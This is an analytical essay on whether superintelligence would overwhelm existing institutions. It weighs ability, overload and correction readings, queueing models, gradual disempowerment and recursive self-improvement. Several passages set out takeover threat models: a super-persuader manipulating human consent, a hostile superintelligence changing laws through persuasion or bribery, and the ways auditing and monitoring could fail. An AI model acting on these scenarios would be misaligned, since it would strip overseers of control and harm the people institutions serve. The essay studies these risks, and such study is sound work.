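# Would superintelligence differ in kind from advanced AI? Whether existing institutions could absorb its consequences

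## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would greatly exceed the best humans, and human organisations, at nearly every cognitive task. Many people who write about it, including some who are trying to build it, think it would differ in kind from today's AI, and that laws, markets, government agencies and professions could not handle its consequences. Others expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with institutions adapting along the way.

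People often confuse this dispute with the one about how fast AI will improve. Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the take-off. A fast take-off, lasting days to months, would leave institutions little time to adapt, but a slow one, lasting decades, could still end in machines that no court or regulator can assess. A laboratory could also build a superintelligence quickly while the rest of the world adopts it slowly.

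### From advanced AI to superintelligence

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic definition of superintelligence in 1965. He described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" (both quotations are reprinted on organism.earth). The usual name for the process now is recursive self-improvement.

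Good compared the machine with individuals, which is a lower standard than it seems because no individual could design a whole airliner or run a tax system. A machine that outperformed every individual might still fall short of a large firm or a research field, and institutions already deal with firms whose combined knowledge no single official has. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by three leaders of OpenAI, called it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. Such systems would be hard to regulate, but regulators have some experience with large corporations.

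Advanced AI is highly capable and superhuman at some tasks, but people and organisations still outperform it at others. Superintelligence would outperform them at a wider range of tasks and by a larger margin, so a record score on one test is little evidence that a system is superintelligent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which shaped much of the later discussion. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. To meet Bostrom's definition, its overall performance must vastly outstrip that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains, according to *Collective superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online encyclopaedia. A quality superintelligence is at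 least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to the companion entry *Quality superintelligence*. It can do things that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom thought that each form could eventually lead to the others, so they differ only in what they can do directly.

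But they would cause institutions different problems. A machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in about nine hours, and no human official could keep up with it. A quality superintelligence would be a problem even for an official with unlimited time. The collective form is the most like an institution, since a company or a government is also a set of smaller minds organised to do more than any of them could alone. According to the guide, such bodies are slow compared with their members. A shop employee can stop a thief at once, but only because the company has already spent months or years working out procedures and incentives.

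*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the same forum, objects that Bostrom never properly defined intelligence and used three different conceptions of it. If that is right, it undermines any argument that goes directly from "more intelligent" to "more powerful". It is less of a problem for claims about institutions, as long as those claims are stated in terms of which tasks systems complete, how fast they complete them, and whether anyone else can check the result.

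In the United States, the word has recently taken on a much looser meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the order takes its definition from an existing statute. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which would include a spam filter. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had already pointed out that the president was taking over an existing technical term. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), advises that the order changes federal terminology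 but does not change the scope of federal law unless Congress amends the statutes. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that meet or come close to the older, stricter definition. The dispute about institutions concerns superintelligence in that older sense, so a federal document about "Super Intelligence" may not be relevant to it.

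### What it means to absorb a change

An institution is a lasting body or set of rules through which a society makes decisions and corrects its errors. Courts, regulators, markets, professions and legislatures are all institutions. For example, a drug regulator's staff may notice that patients on a certain medicine are falling ill, judge whether the medicine is the cause, and pull it from sale if they conclude that it is. If they are wrong, a court or a later review can put the medicine back on sale.

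Institutional capacity is the number and difficulty of the problems an institution can notice, judge and act on in a given time. An institution can have spare capacity in one respect and too little in another. For example, a court with a light docket may still be unable to follow technical evidence. A step that has not sped up is a bottleneck that limits the speed of the whole process, so detecting harmful drugs faster does little good if hearings still take two years.

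OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) gives a useful example of success. People protected the internet by building the whole field of cybersecurity rather than relying on a single policy or company. Its encryption protocols, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams brought the risk down "to a level society could live with". By this standard, society can absorb a change even if some people get hurt, but the harm must stay tolerable and people must still be able to find and fix their mistakes.

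The claim also leaves open how to count new institutions. Suppose governments coped with superintelligence by founding a world inspectorate with powers that no international body has ever held. Some would call that adaptation, and others would call it proof that existing institutions were not enough. A more informative test is whether institutions needed unprecedented powers or speed to cope. If they did, the claim of a difference in kind was at least partly right. If legislatures, courts and standards bodies managed by ordinary means, such as new statutes, bigger budgets and new legal precedents, the claim fails.

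Institutions are slow to adapt even to ordinary change. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, write that countries usually need years, and sometimes decades, to work out sound international rules and bodies and put them into practice. They expect turbulence to do damage domestically too, because legislators may rush through bad rules or write good ones that fail to keep pace with the technology.

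### Who draws the line, and where

The idea of a break is older than modern AI. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, traces it to a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, in which John von Neumann foresaw a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, and he placed the break at the creation of superhuman minds. Without them, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In his view, the human capacity to absorb technology already limits ordinary progress, and superhuman minds would lift that limit, whereas the usual worry is that they would overwhelm this capacity. His view leaves open whether human institutions would still do the absorbing.

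In 2023 OpenAI's leaders distinguished superintelligence from existing AI in order to propose different policies for each. They thought the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies, and that society's likely ways of handling them were appropriate. Superintelligence, however, would have "power beyond any technology yet created". They wanted its leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. They also wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. Companies working below the threshold would need no licences or audits. This proposal is a little hard to reconcile with a difference in kind, because the same leaders compared superintelligence with nuclear energy and synthetic biology,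 and their remedy copies an agency that has existed since 1957. They claimed that the arrangements suited to the internet would be inadequate, which is a weaker claim than that every human institution would be.

Bostrom and colleagues are more careful about what they assert. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence arrives this century, that it can replace almost all human labour, and that economic growth speeds up enormously. They then ask in which direction policy should shift from wherever it stands now, and answer that fast decisions and technical understanding among top decision-makers would matter more than they normally do. This identifies what institutions would need, but does not show that they would be unable to get it.

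OpenAI stated the divide most sharply in November 2025, when it described two schools of thought. The first holds that AI is a "normal technology" that will progress like the printing press or the internet, that society will have a chance to adapt, and that conventional policy tools should work. The second holds that superintelligence will develop and spread "in ways and at a speed humanity has not seen before". If the second is right, OpenAI says not to expect typical regulation to do much, and it would work closely with the executive branches of several governments, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. In support of the first school, OpenAI notes that computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and daily life mostly carried on. The company expects daily life to keep feeling "surprisingly constant" through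 years of rapid progress. Both of its statements also put its existing products on the lightly regulated side of the line, and readers should take that interest into account.

The first school takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor are the main opponents of the claim. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, and people and organisations to stay in control. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and warn that drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

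Narayanan and Kapoor forecast, as the median outcome, AI that is far more advanced than today's but that institutions can still manage. They write that they do not know what might follow it, so they are not quite claiming that institutions could absorb a superintelligence. If institutions handle advanced AI well, that would confirm the forecast but leave open what would happen if a superintelligence arrived.

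### Three readings and their tests

The claim that institutions could not cope can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not bear on the others. In each case, if more staff, money and time would solve the problem, the difference is one of degree, however large.

On the *ability reading*, superintelligence does things that no human institution can match or understand. According to Giella, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Difficulty imagining control is weak evidence that control would fail, and nobody has a scale for measuring whether a system is 1000 times smarter. Bostrom and colleagues give a more definite example, the "super-persuader", a system that can talk almost any unaided person into almost any deal. Much of law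 and commerce relies on consent, and consent given to such a system would be poor evidence of what the person wanted.

Showing that people cannot understand a system's work would not be enough to establish the ability reading. Regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully knows because trials show whether they work, and checking a result is often much easier than producing it. The ability reading would gain support if expert reviewers, with ample time and help from weaker AI, approved bad designs about as often as good ones and did worse as the systems improved. Evidence against it would include reviewers still telling good work from bad as the gap in ability widens, or human organisations reaching the same results by their own methods. For the super-persuader, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent should perhaps be valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. If people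 with such advisers can resist, then the existing practice of having a lawyer advise a client can be extended to this case.

On the *overload reading*, institutions might be able to manage each consequence alone, but the consequences arrive faster than institutions can deal with them. Suppose a regulator receives λ problems a month and can settle μ. As long as λ exceeds μ, the backlog grows by λ − μ every month. A regulator that receives 110 cases a month and can settle 100 will have 240 waiting after two years. If it then hires enough people to settle 120 a month, it will clear the backlog in another two years. A backlog by itself therefore shows only a difference of degree. The problem is more serious if λ keeps doubling while μ grows no faster than budgets and training allow, because then no single round of hiring closes the gap for long. Bostrom and colleagues see two ways out: governance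 that moves much faster than treaty-making (raising μ), or the power to slow AI down (lowering λ).

Response times that lengthen across many institutions at once, despite new money and AI tools, would support the overload reading. One clogged court system would not be enough, since courts had backlogs before AI. It would count against the reading if capacity kept pace, perhaps because officials used AI themselves. Slow diffusion, in which firms, professions and governments take up a technology gradually, would also count against it, since the consequences would then never come in a rush. Advanced AI could overload institutions without superintelligence, so present strain is better evidence that AI can cause overload than that superintelligence would differ in kind.

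Institutions survive their frequent mistakes because people can find and correct them. On the *correction reading*, institutions lose the means to do this. The AI need not be fast or incomprehensible. Bostrom and colleagues describe how automated security and surveillance could keep a regime in power without the support of the public or wider elites, who might otherwise have forced it to change course. They also consider digital minds with voting rights, which could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters, so that elections no longer protected humans. A more mundane route is dependence, where officials know that a system is making errors but cannot switch it off because hospitals and banks run on it.

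The correction reading would be supported if a body with the legal power to stop or reverse an AI system found an error and then could not use that power. Recalls, shutdowns and reversals that kept working as the stakes rose would count against it. But a clean record is weak evidence, because it would not show mistakes that nobody can detect, and a permanent loss of control happens once, with no earlier cases to learn from. Auditors can get better evidence by planting faults and counting how many the overseers catch. If the catch rate fell as systems grew more capable, that would be a warning while there was still time to act.

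## Arguments from theory for and against a difference in kind

No one has a superintelligence to experiment on, so both sides rely heavily on theory. A good argument for a difference in kind has to identify something that institutions could not survive. Showing that AI is unlike earlier inventions would not be enough. As an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional points out, no general-purpose technology has ever been "normal", because each has changed human affairs in its own way, and institutions survived those changes. The argument also has to apply only to superintelligence. If it already applies to advanced AI, people can test it sooner, but it gives no reason to expect institutions to fail at superintelligence in particular.

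### The comparison with other primates

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet people decide how much forest chimpanzees keep. The usual argument is that people have this power because they are more intelligent, so a machine more intelligent than people would end up in charge of them. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, summarizes the argument as a warning that humans should be as wary of more capable successors as chimpanzees ought to be of humans. If the comparison holds, it supports the ability reading, because chimpanzees could not regulate a logging company even if there were more of them or they had more time.

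Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes the usual explanation for human power, arguing that it comes mainly from sharing discoveries and accumulating them over generations. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence in present-day America can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. On this view, we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo what a hundred thousand people can build together.

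That would leave institutions with a good deal of leverage. If power comes from taking part in a society, an AI system's power depends on whether people employ it, listen to it and let it own things. Courts and legislatures help to set those terms, whereas chimpanzees had no such terms to set for humans. Greater intelligence also does not always lead to control. Grace notes, for example, that elephants do not rule gnats.

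The objection applies strongly to advanced AI but much less to superintelligence. Grace is discussing systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, whereas a superintelligence would by definition outperform even large organisations. Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing society's accumulated knowledge and at coordinating with each other, which are the abilities that Grace credits for human success.

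### Whether ability levels off near the human level

The primate comparison is worrying only if AI can far exceed human ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that nothing limits AI to the human level. Its main example is the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero became better than any human in three days, starting with no knowledge of Go and without seeing any human games.

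MIRI adds physical reasons to doubt a ceiling. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Evolution had trouble enlarging the human brain because a wider birth canal would have made it harder to walk upright, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also expects AI to speed up its own improvement, but the case against a ceiling does not depend on that.

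All this makes it unlikely that the human level is a natural limit. It is weaker evidence about how far above that level AI could get in the work that institutions do. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won each one, but a tax reform happens once and takes years to show its effects. The hardware figures are mostly about speed and scale, so they bear more on overload than on whether people could understand the results.

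Grace suggests sorting tasks by their headroom, meaning the room for improvement above human performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because good players already play it perfectly, while mental arithmetic has a lot, because people are bad at it. In a contest, an AI system might easily beat a person, but if both sides have one, neither ends up better off. Grace imagines excellent AI prosecutors facing excellent AI defence lawyers, with outcomes much the same as before. Courts, elections and markets rely on contests, so they might withstand an enormous rise in ability if everyone shared in it. They would be in trouble much sooner if only one side had the better system, which could happen with advanced AI.

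### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that arguing over levels of intelligence is a mistake. They write that intelligence has no agreed definition that works across species and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. They think power is what matters for society, and they define it as the ability to modify one's environment. People have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can do far more because they have better tools, and AI is another tool. The right comparison is therefore between an AI system and people who are using AI themselves, and institutions can employ such people.

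In 2025 they restated their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not escape them by improving its own design. For example, a drug designed by even a very clever system would still have to go through trials.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to advance very fast, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that a fuzzy concept can still allow clear comparisons at the extremes. Whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person depends on how one measures, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person on any sensible measure. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

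This deals with the doubt about definitions but not with the point about power. A jumbo jet is much larger than an air traffic controller but still needs permission to take off. The AI Futures Project replies that laboratories with a superintelligence could use it to influence the bureaucracies in their way. So the dispute is partly about whether a superintelligence could persuade officials to lift the limits, in which case the limits would not be external to it.

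Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. A machine gains a decisive advantage in chess from sheer calculation, but they think much of the error in forecasting is irreducible and a trained team with simple tools is already close to the limit. In slides from a World Bank talk, Narayanan lists chess as a task with computational limits, writing as one with intrinsic limits and medical research as one with limits of knowledge, and concludes that most tasks are not like chess.

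The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible, but sees no reason why the limit should lie exactly at the level of the best humans. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best forecasters. Then the political scientist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with unusually good records, and researchers later found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this history supports them, since the limit moves as data and tools improve, and people can use the tools too. That makes their prediction harder to refute, because any AI system that outperforms people may soon become a tool they use. But someone could still test it by giving a good team the best AI available and checking whether the team forecasts better than the AI alone.

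There is already some evidence from forecasting. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's running test of forecasting accuracy, but none had clearly beaten them. If Cassi AI's entry and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed between them would appear about 41% of the time.

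Good Judgment, a forecasting firm with an interest in the value of human superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the test includes questions about World Cup goals and temperature records, which reward data more than judgement about new political situations. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. On another platform, Metaculus, general-purpose models were still far from the level of professional forecasters in May 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, though that comparison left out systems built specially for forecasting. Parity is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but we would also see it if AI were on its way past the human level, so the next few rounds will be more informative than this one.

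### Limits to prediction

Physics limits how well anyone, including a superintelligence, can do some tasks. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) discusses chaotic systems, in which any uncertainty about the present grows exponentially. The standard example is the weather, where after about ten days the best simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

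If the error in a forecast starts at *e*, doubles every *d* days, and makes the forecast useless once it reaches *E*, the forecast lasts *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days. If the error doubles daily, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. A superintelligence could therefore have far better instruments than any weather service and still be unable to forecast much further ahead.

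Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable too. That would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

Readers who commented on their post replied that good planners do not need long-range predictions. An expert pinball player, for example, keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and avoids the chaotic parts of the table. One commenter added that an AI system able to imitate ten trillion clever, conscientious people, each working at a hundred times human speed, would not be omniscient but would be far more capable than people. An AI could therefore be too capable for any institution to match, even though chaos prevents it from foreseeing everything.

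Another comment is more useful to institutions because it describes a possible defence. If people's minds are chaotic, an AI system would have to keep renewing its influence over them, and a person could escape that influence by going away for a while. Courts already use a version of this defence when they isolate a jury.

### Controlling what nobody can match

Institutions may not need to match an AI system's abilities to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend auditing AI systems before and during use, monitoring them so that people can step in when something goes wrong, and giving each system access only to what it needs. They use the example of phishing, in which fake messages are used to steal passwords. The best defences are mail filters, browser warnings and staff training, none of which requires control over what people can write. In their newsletter, they say that controlling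 AI does not seem particularly hard, even without first giving it the right values.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to the human level, and that they might work indefinitely if AI never got much further. But it objects that ordinary security rests on assumptions that a hostile superintelligence would break: that defenders know which of their own tools they can trust, that attackers spend less than a government would, and that hackers cannot rewrite the law, even if they evade it. Intelligence agencies cannot rely on these assumptions, so besides securing their computers, they worry that their own employees may be secretly working for the other side.

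The point about the law matters most for institutions. A tax office can beat a taxpayer with much cleverer accountants because courts and police back it, and the accountants cannot remove them. A superintelligence that could change the law, by persuasion or bribery, would not face that obstacle. However, the reply assumes that the system or someone directing it is hostile. Without that assumption, auditing and monitoring might be enough at any level of ability. On the ability reading, showing that control would fail therefore requires both superintelligence and a reason to expect hostile use or hostile aims.

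### How a queue turns degree into kind

The overload reading does not require machines to be hostile or incomprehensible. Its weak point is that more work sounds like only a difference of degree, but queueing theory shows how a difference of degree can become a difference in kind. The example below uses invented figures for an imaginary agency.

An agency can close 100 cases a month, one at a time. Cases arrive at random, following a Poisson process, and take a random time to close, following an exponential distribution. The load, ρ, is the number of arrivals divided by the number the agency can close. If ρ is below 1, then in the long run the agency goes from *n* open cases to *n* + 1 as often as it goes from *n* + 1 to *n*. Having *n* + 1 cases open is therefore ρ times as likely as having *n* open, so the chance of having exactly *n* open is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, and the average number open is ρ/(1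 − ρ).

| Arrivals a month | Load | Average open cases | Average time to close a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 1 | 0.6 days |
| 90 | 90% | 9 | 3 days |
| 99 | 99% | 99 | 1 month |
| 110 | 110% | grows by 10 a month | keeps lengthening |

When arrivals rise from 90 to 99 a month, the work grows by 10% but the wait grows tenfold. As long as arrivals stay below 100, the agency eventually catches up after a bad month. Above that, the backlog grows without limit. The institution can then no longer recover from setbacks, even though its cases are no harder and its officials are no less competent.

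The formula gives long-run averages, which the queue takes much longer to reach near full load. In this example, it takes roughly four months to settle at 90% load and about 33 years at 99%. A real agency would get many new budgets in that time, so the exact figure of 99 cases has little practical meaning. The slow settling also means that an agency close to its limit can look healthy for years.

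Triage, or handling the most serious cases first, helps a great deal. Suppose arrivals rise to 120 a month, 30 of them serious, and staff drop everything else when a serious case comes in. Serious cases then use only 30% of the agency's capacity, and on average fewer than one is open at a time. The remaining capacity is 70 cases a month, so with 90 minor cases arriving, their backlog grows by 20 a month. People with minor cases suffer, but the agency still does its most important work. Triage stops helping if staff cannot quickly tell which cases are serious, or if the serious ones alone exceed capacity. If serious cases doubled every year, they would reach the agency's capacity of 100 a month in about 21 months.

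Extra staff also work well against a one-off rise. Doubling the agency's capacity to 200 would bring the average number of open cases down to 1.5, even with 120 arrivals a month. If arrivals doubled every year, the same increase would delay overload by one year. AI tools could do better, because their capacity can grow along with arrivals. If AI raised both arrivals and closures tenfold, the load would stay the same and the agency would close each case in a tenth of the time. AI would therefore overload the agency only if it sped up the arrival of cases more than their closure.

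There are some reasons to expect the people who create cases for institutions to adopt AI faster than the people who close them. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that AI lets people do things at volumes and speeds they never could before, and that Narayanan and Kapoor only touch on this risk. The AI Futures Project expects the most aggressive users of AI to set the pace, and government agencies are rarely among them. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in legal services, competition can turn productivity gains into an arms race of little use to society. They also point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, and they cite such barriers as reasons to expect AI to spread slowly. But an agency that is slow to adopt AI will also be slow to raise its capacity, so slow diffusion protects institutions only if it slows the people who create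 cases at least as much as the people who close them.

None of this requires superintelligence. The load depends on how many cases arrive and how long each one takes, so a cheap program that writes plausible complaints would raise it. A superintelligence might raise both factors, since its work could take longer to check. If both doubled, the load would quadruple, but the mechanism would be the same.

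### Institutions that need people

An institution might understand AI well and keep up with it, yet gradually stop serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. It argues that governments, economies and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. A government needs people to work, pay taxes and serve in its army and police, so it cannot treat them too badly, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. This dependence is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

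AI that does people's work more cheaply would remove firms' and governments' dependence on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose their wages and therefore their influence as customers. A government that taxed the profits of AI companies instead of wages would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. Competition would speed this up, since firms and countries that kept people in charge would lose ground to those that did not.

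Obvious remedies could make matters worse. If the state paid an income to everyone who had lost a job, people would depend more on the state just as the state depended less on them. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws. This account is the purest form of the correction reading, because people might still notice a bad policy but would have little leverage to make anyone reverse it.

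Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, rely less on taxing their citizens, and so can be less responsive to them. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not show that this result is inevitable. Norway remained a democracy after becoming a major oil exporter, though it was already a democracy before it found oil. If that is why it remained one, countries with strong institutions before AI arrives would have a better chance of avoiding the same result.

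Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the driving force and society as something it acts on. In Jedlička's view, their account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, and it shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička borrows an image from a book on the history of war, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People also respond to what they expect, not only to what has happened. Customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and the expectation of powerful AI could similarly set off mass movements long before the AI exists.

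This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because Jedlička expects serious social conflict, which can also wreck institutions. Kulveit and colleagues had also considered whether people would notice and resist. They think resistance might fail, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and AI surveillance could stop protests before they started. Much depends on timing, because a strike works only while employers still need the strikers. People would therefore have the most leverage early on, before they had much reason to protest.

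Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that institutions will stop needing people. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. But they also think that a person who had to approve every AI decision would either approve them without real scrutiny or lose out to a less careful competitor. Their forecast therefore depends on whether lighter methods, such as audits and monitoring, leave people with real power to say no. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, labour's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. If people's role shrank by these measures while governments stayed as responsive as before, that would count against the theory.

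Kulveit and colleagues assume AI that can compete with people in almost every role. That is a demanding condition, but AI could meet it without being superintelligent, by doing the work as well as people for much less money. Their theory does not require a sudden jump in ability or a plot by the machines.

### Power without rogue AI

People also can't correct a mistake if it kills or disables those who would have corrected it. Nielsen thinks the debate has focused too much on machines that escape control, when the basic danger is the power they would give anyone who commanded them. An obedient superintelligence would help a doomsday cult as readily as a hospital. Developers can train their systems to refuse, but others can cheaply remove that training or build systems without it, and armed forces are unlikely to accept an AI that withholds dangerous knowledge from them.

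The worry rests on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some technology could be cheap and easy to make yet capable of ending humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin" and accepts that nobody knows of one so far. Candidates include an engineered virus and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

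Here too, a change of degree can become a change in kind. Nielsen suggests that a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid using the weapons, but that one with thousands of rogue nuclear actors could not. If each holder independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of using a weapon in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did so that year would be about 0.9% with nine holders and over 99% with 5,000. Deterrence and treaties that work tolerably well with nine holders would be close to useless with 5,000.

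Nielsen thinks the best reply is that humanity has always dealt with dangers as they came up. Governments responded to the hole in the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol and to nuclear weapons with the non-proliferation treaty. Nielsen grants that institutions have largely overcome the early problems of thousands of innovations. He also grants that someone in 5000 BCE might have expected ruin if told how much destructive power individuals would one day have, but people instead developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers.

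But that took thousands of years, and people can learn from failure only if they survive the first one. Experts can also be badly wrong about what is coming. Admiral William Leahy, who considered himself an authority on explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also doubts that people could simply switch off a harmful system, since powerful interests would defend even Facebook against a shutdown.

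Nielsen acknowledges that this argument is about inventing destructive technologies in general and has little to do with superintelligence. Superintelligence would speed up the discovery of such technologies and reduce the expertise needed to use them, but an advanced AI that was superhuman only in biology could pose much the same danger.

Mirror bacteria are also an encouraging case. Some scientists had been working towards them out of curiosity. Many of those scientists then helped publish a warning in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work, so the field changed course before anyone was harmed. It helped that very few people had the skills to continue. If AI gave thousands of others those skills, a promise by the leading scientists would no longer be enough to stop the work.

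## Models of how fast AI could improve itself

The scientists who gave up work on mirror bacteria saw the danger in time to stop. Whether institutions would have that much time with superintelligence depends partly on recursive self-improvement. If AI systems could do AI research, each generation might build the next one faster, even without more human researchers or chips. In economists' recent models of this process, the outcome depends mainly on a ratio that people can try to measure.

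### From Good to Christiano

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed, but he had not shown that self-improvement would get stronger with each round. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that an explosion might not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

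In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, another early AI researcher, discussed the most extreme possibility, hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If the doublings took 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on, the quantity would in theory become infinite within two years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026, that real systems typically reach limits long before that and level off in an S-shaped curve.

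Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, popularized the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. In 2008 he debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that one team's system might jump from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours, because every gain would make it better at finding the next. Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations that spread between firms, so a single team would be unlikely to outrun the rest of the world. He also thought the whole economy might one day double every few weeks, so the two disagreed mainly about whether one project could advance that quickly on its own.

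Whether many firms advance together or one system outgrows all the others matters to institutions as much as the speed of improvement does. Firms that advance together can still sue, inspect and undercut one another, which lets courts and markets constrain them. If one system outgrew the rest, there might be nobody strong enough to enforce a court judgment against its owner.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known definition of a slow take-off in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He calls take-off slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so even a slow take-off would bring the fastest growth in history. Unlike a fast take-off, it would give people some years of obvious upheaval as a warning.

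Christiano's test measures world output, which depends on both how fast AI improves and how fast people put it to use. If a laboratory went from human-level AI to superintelligence in a month but let nobody else use the result, world output would hardly change. The models below cover only how fast AI improves.

### The standard model

The level of AI software, *S*, is how much AI can do with a given amount of computing power. It can rise quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. That is about nine and a half doublings of *S*.

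Let *R* be research effort, such as the number of researchers. In the standard model, the growth rate of *S* is proportional to

*R*ᵃ × *S*⁻ᵇ

The exponent *a* describes how much extra research helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent *b* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.5, then once software is four times better, the same researchers improve it at half the rate.

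While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *R* rises in proportion to *S*, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*ᵃ × *S*⁻ᵇ, or *S*ᵃ⁻ᵇ, so progress speeds up if *a*/*b* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

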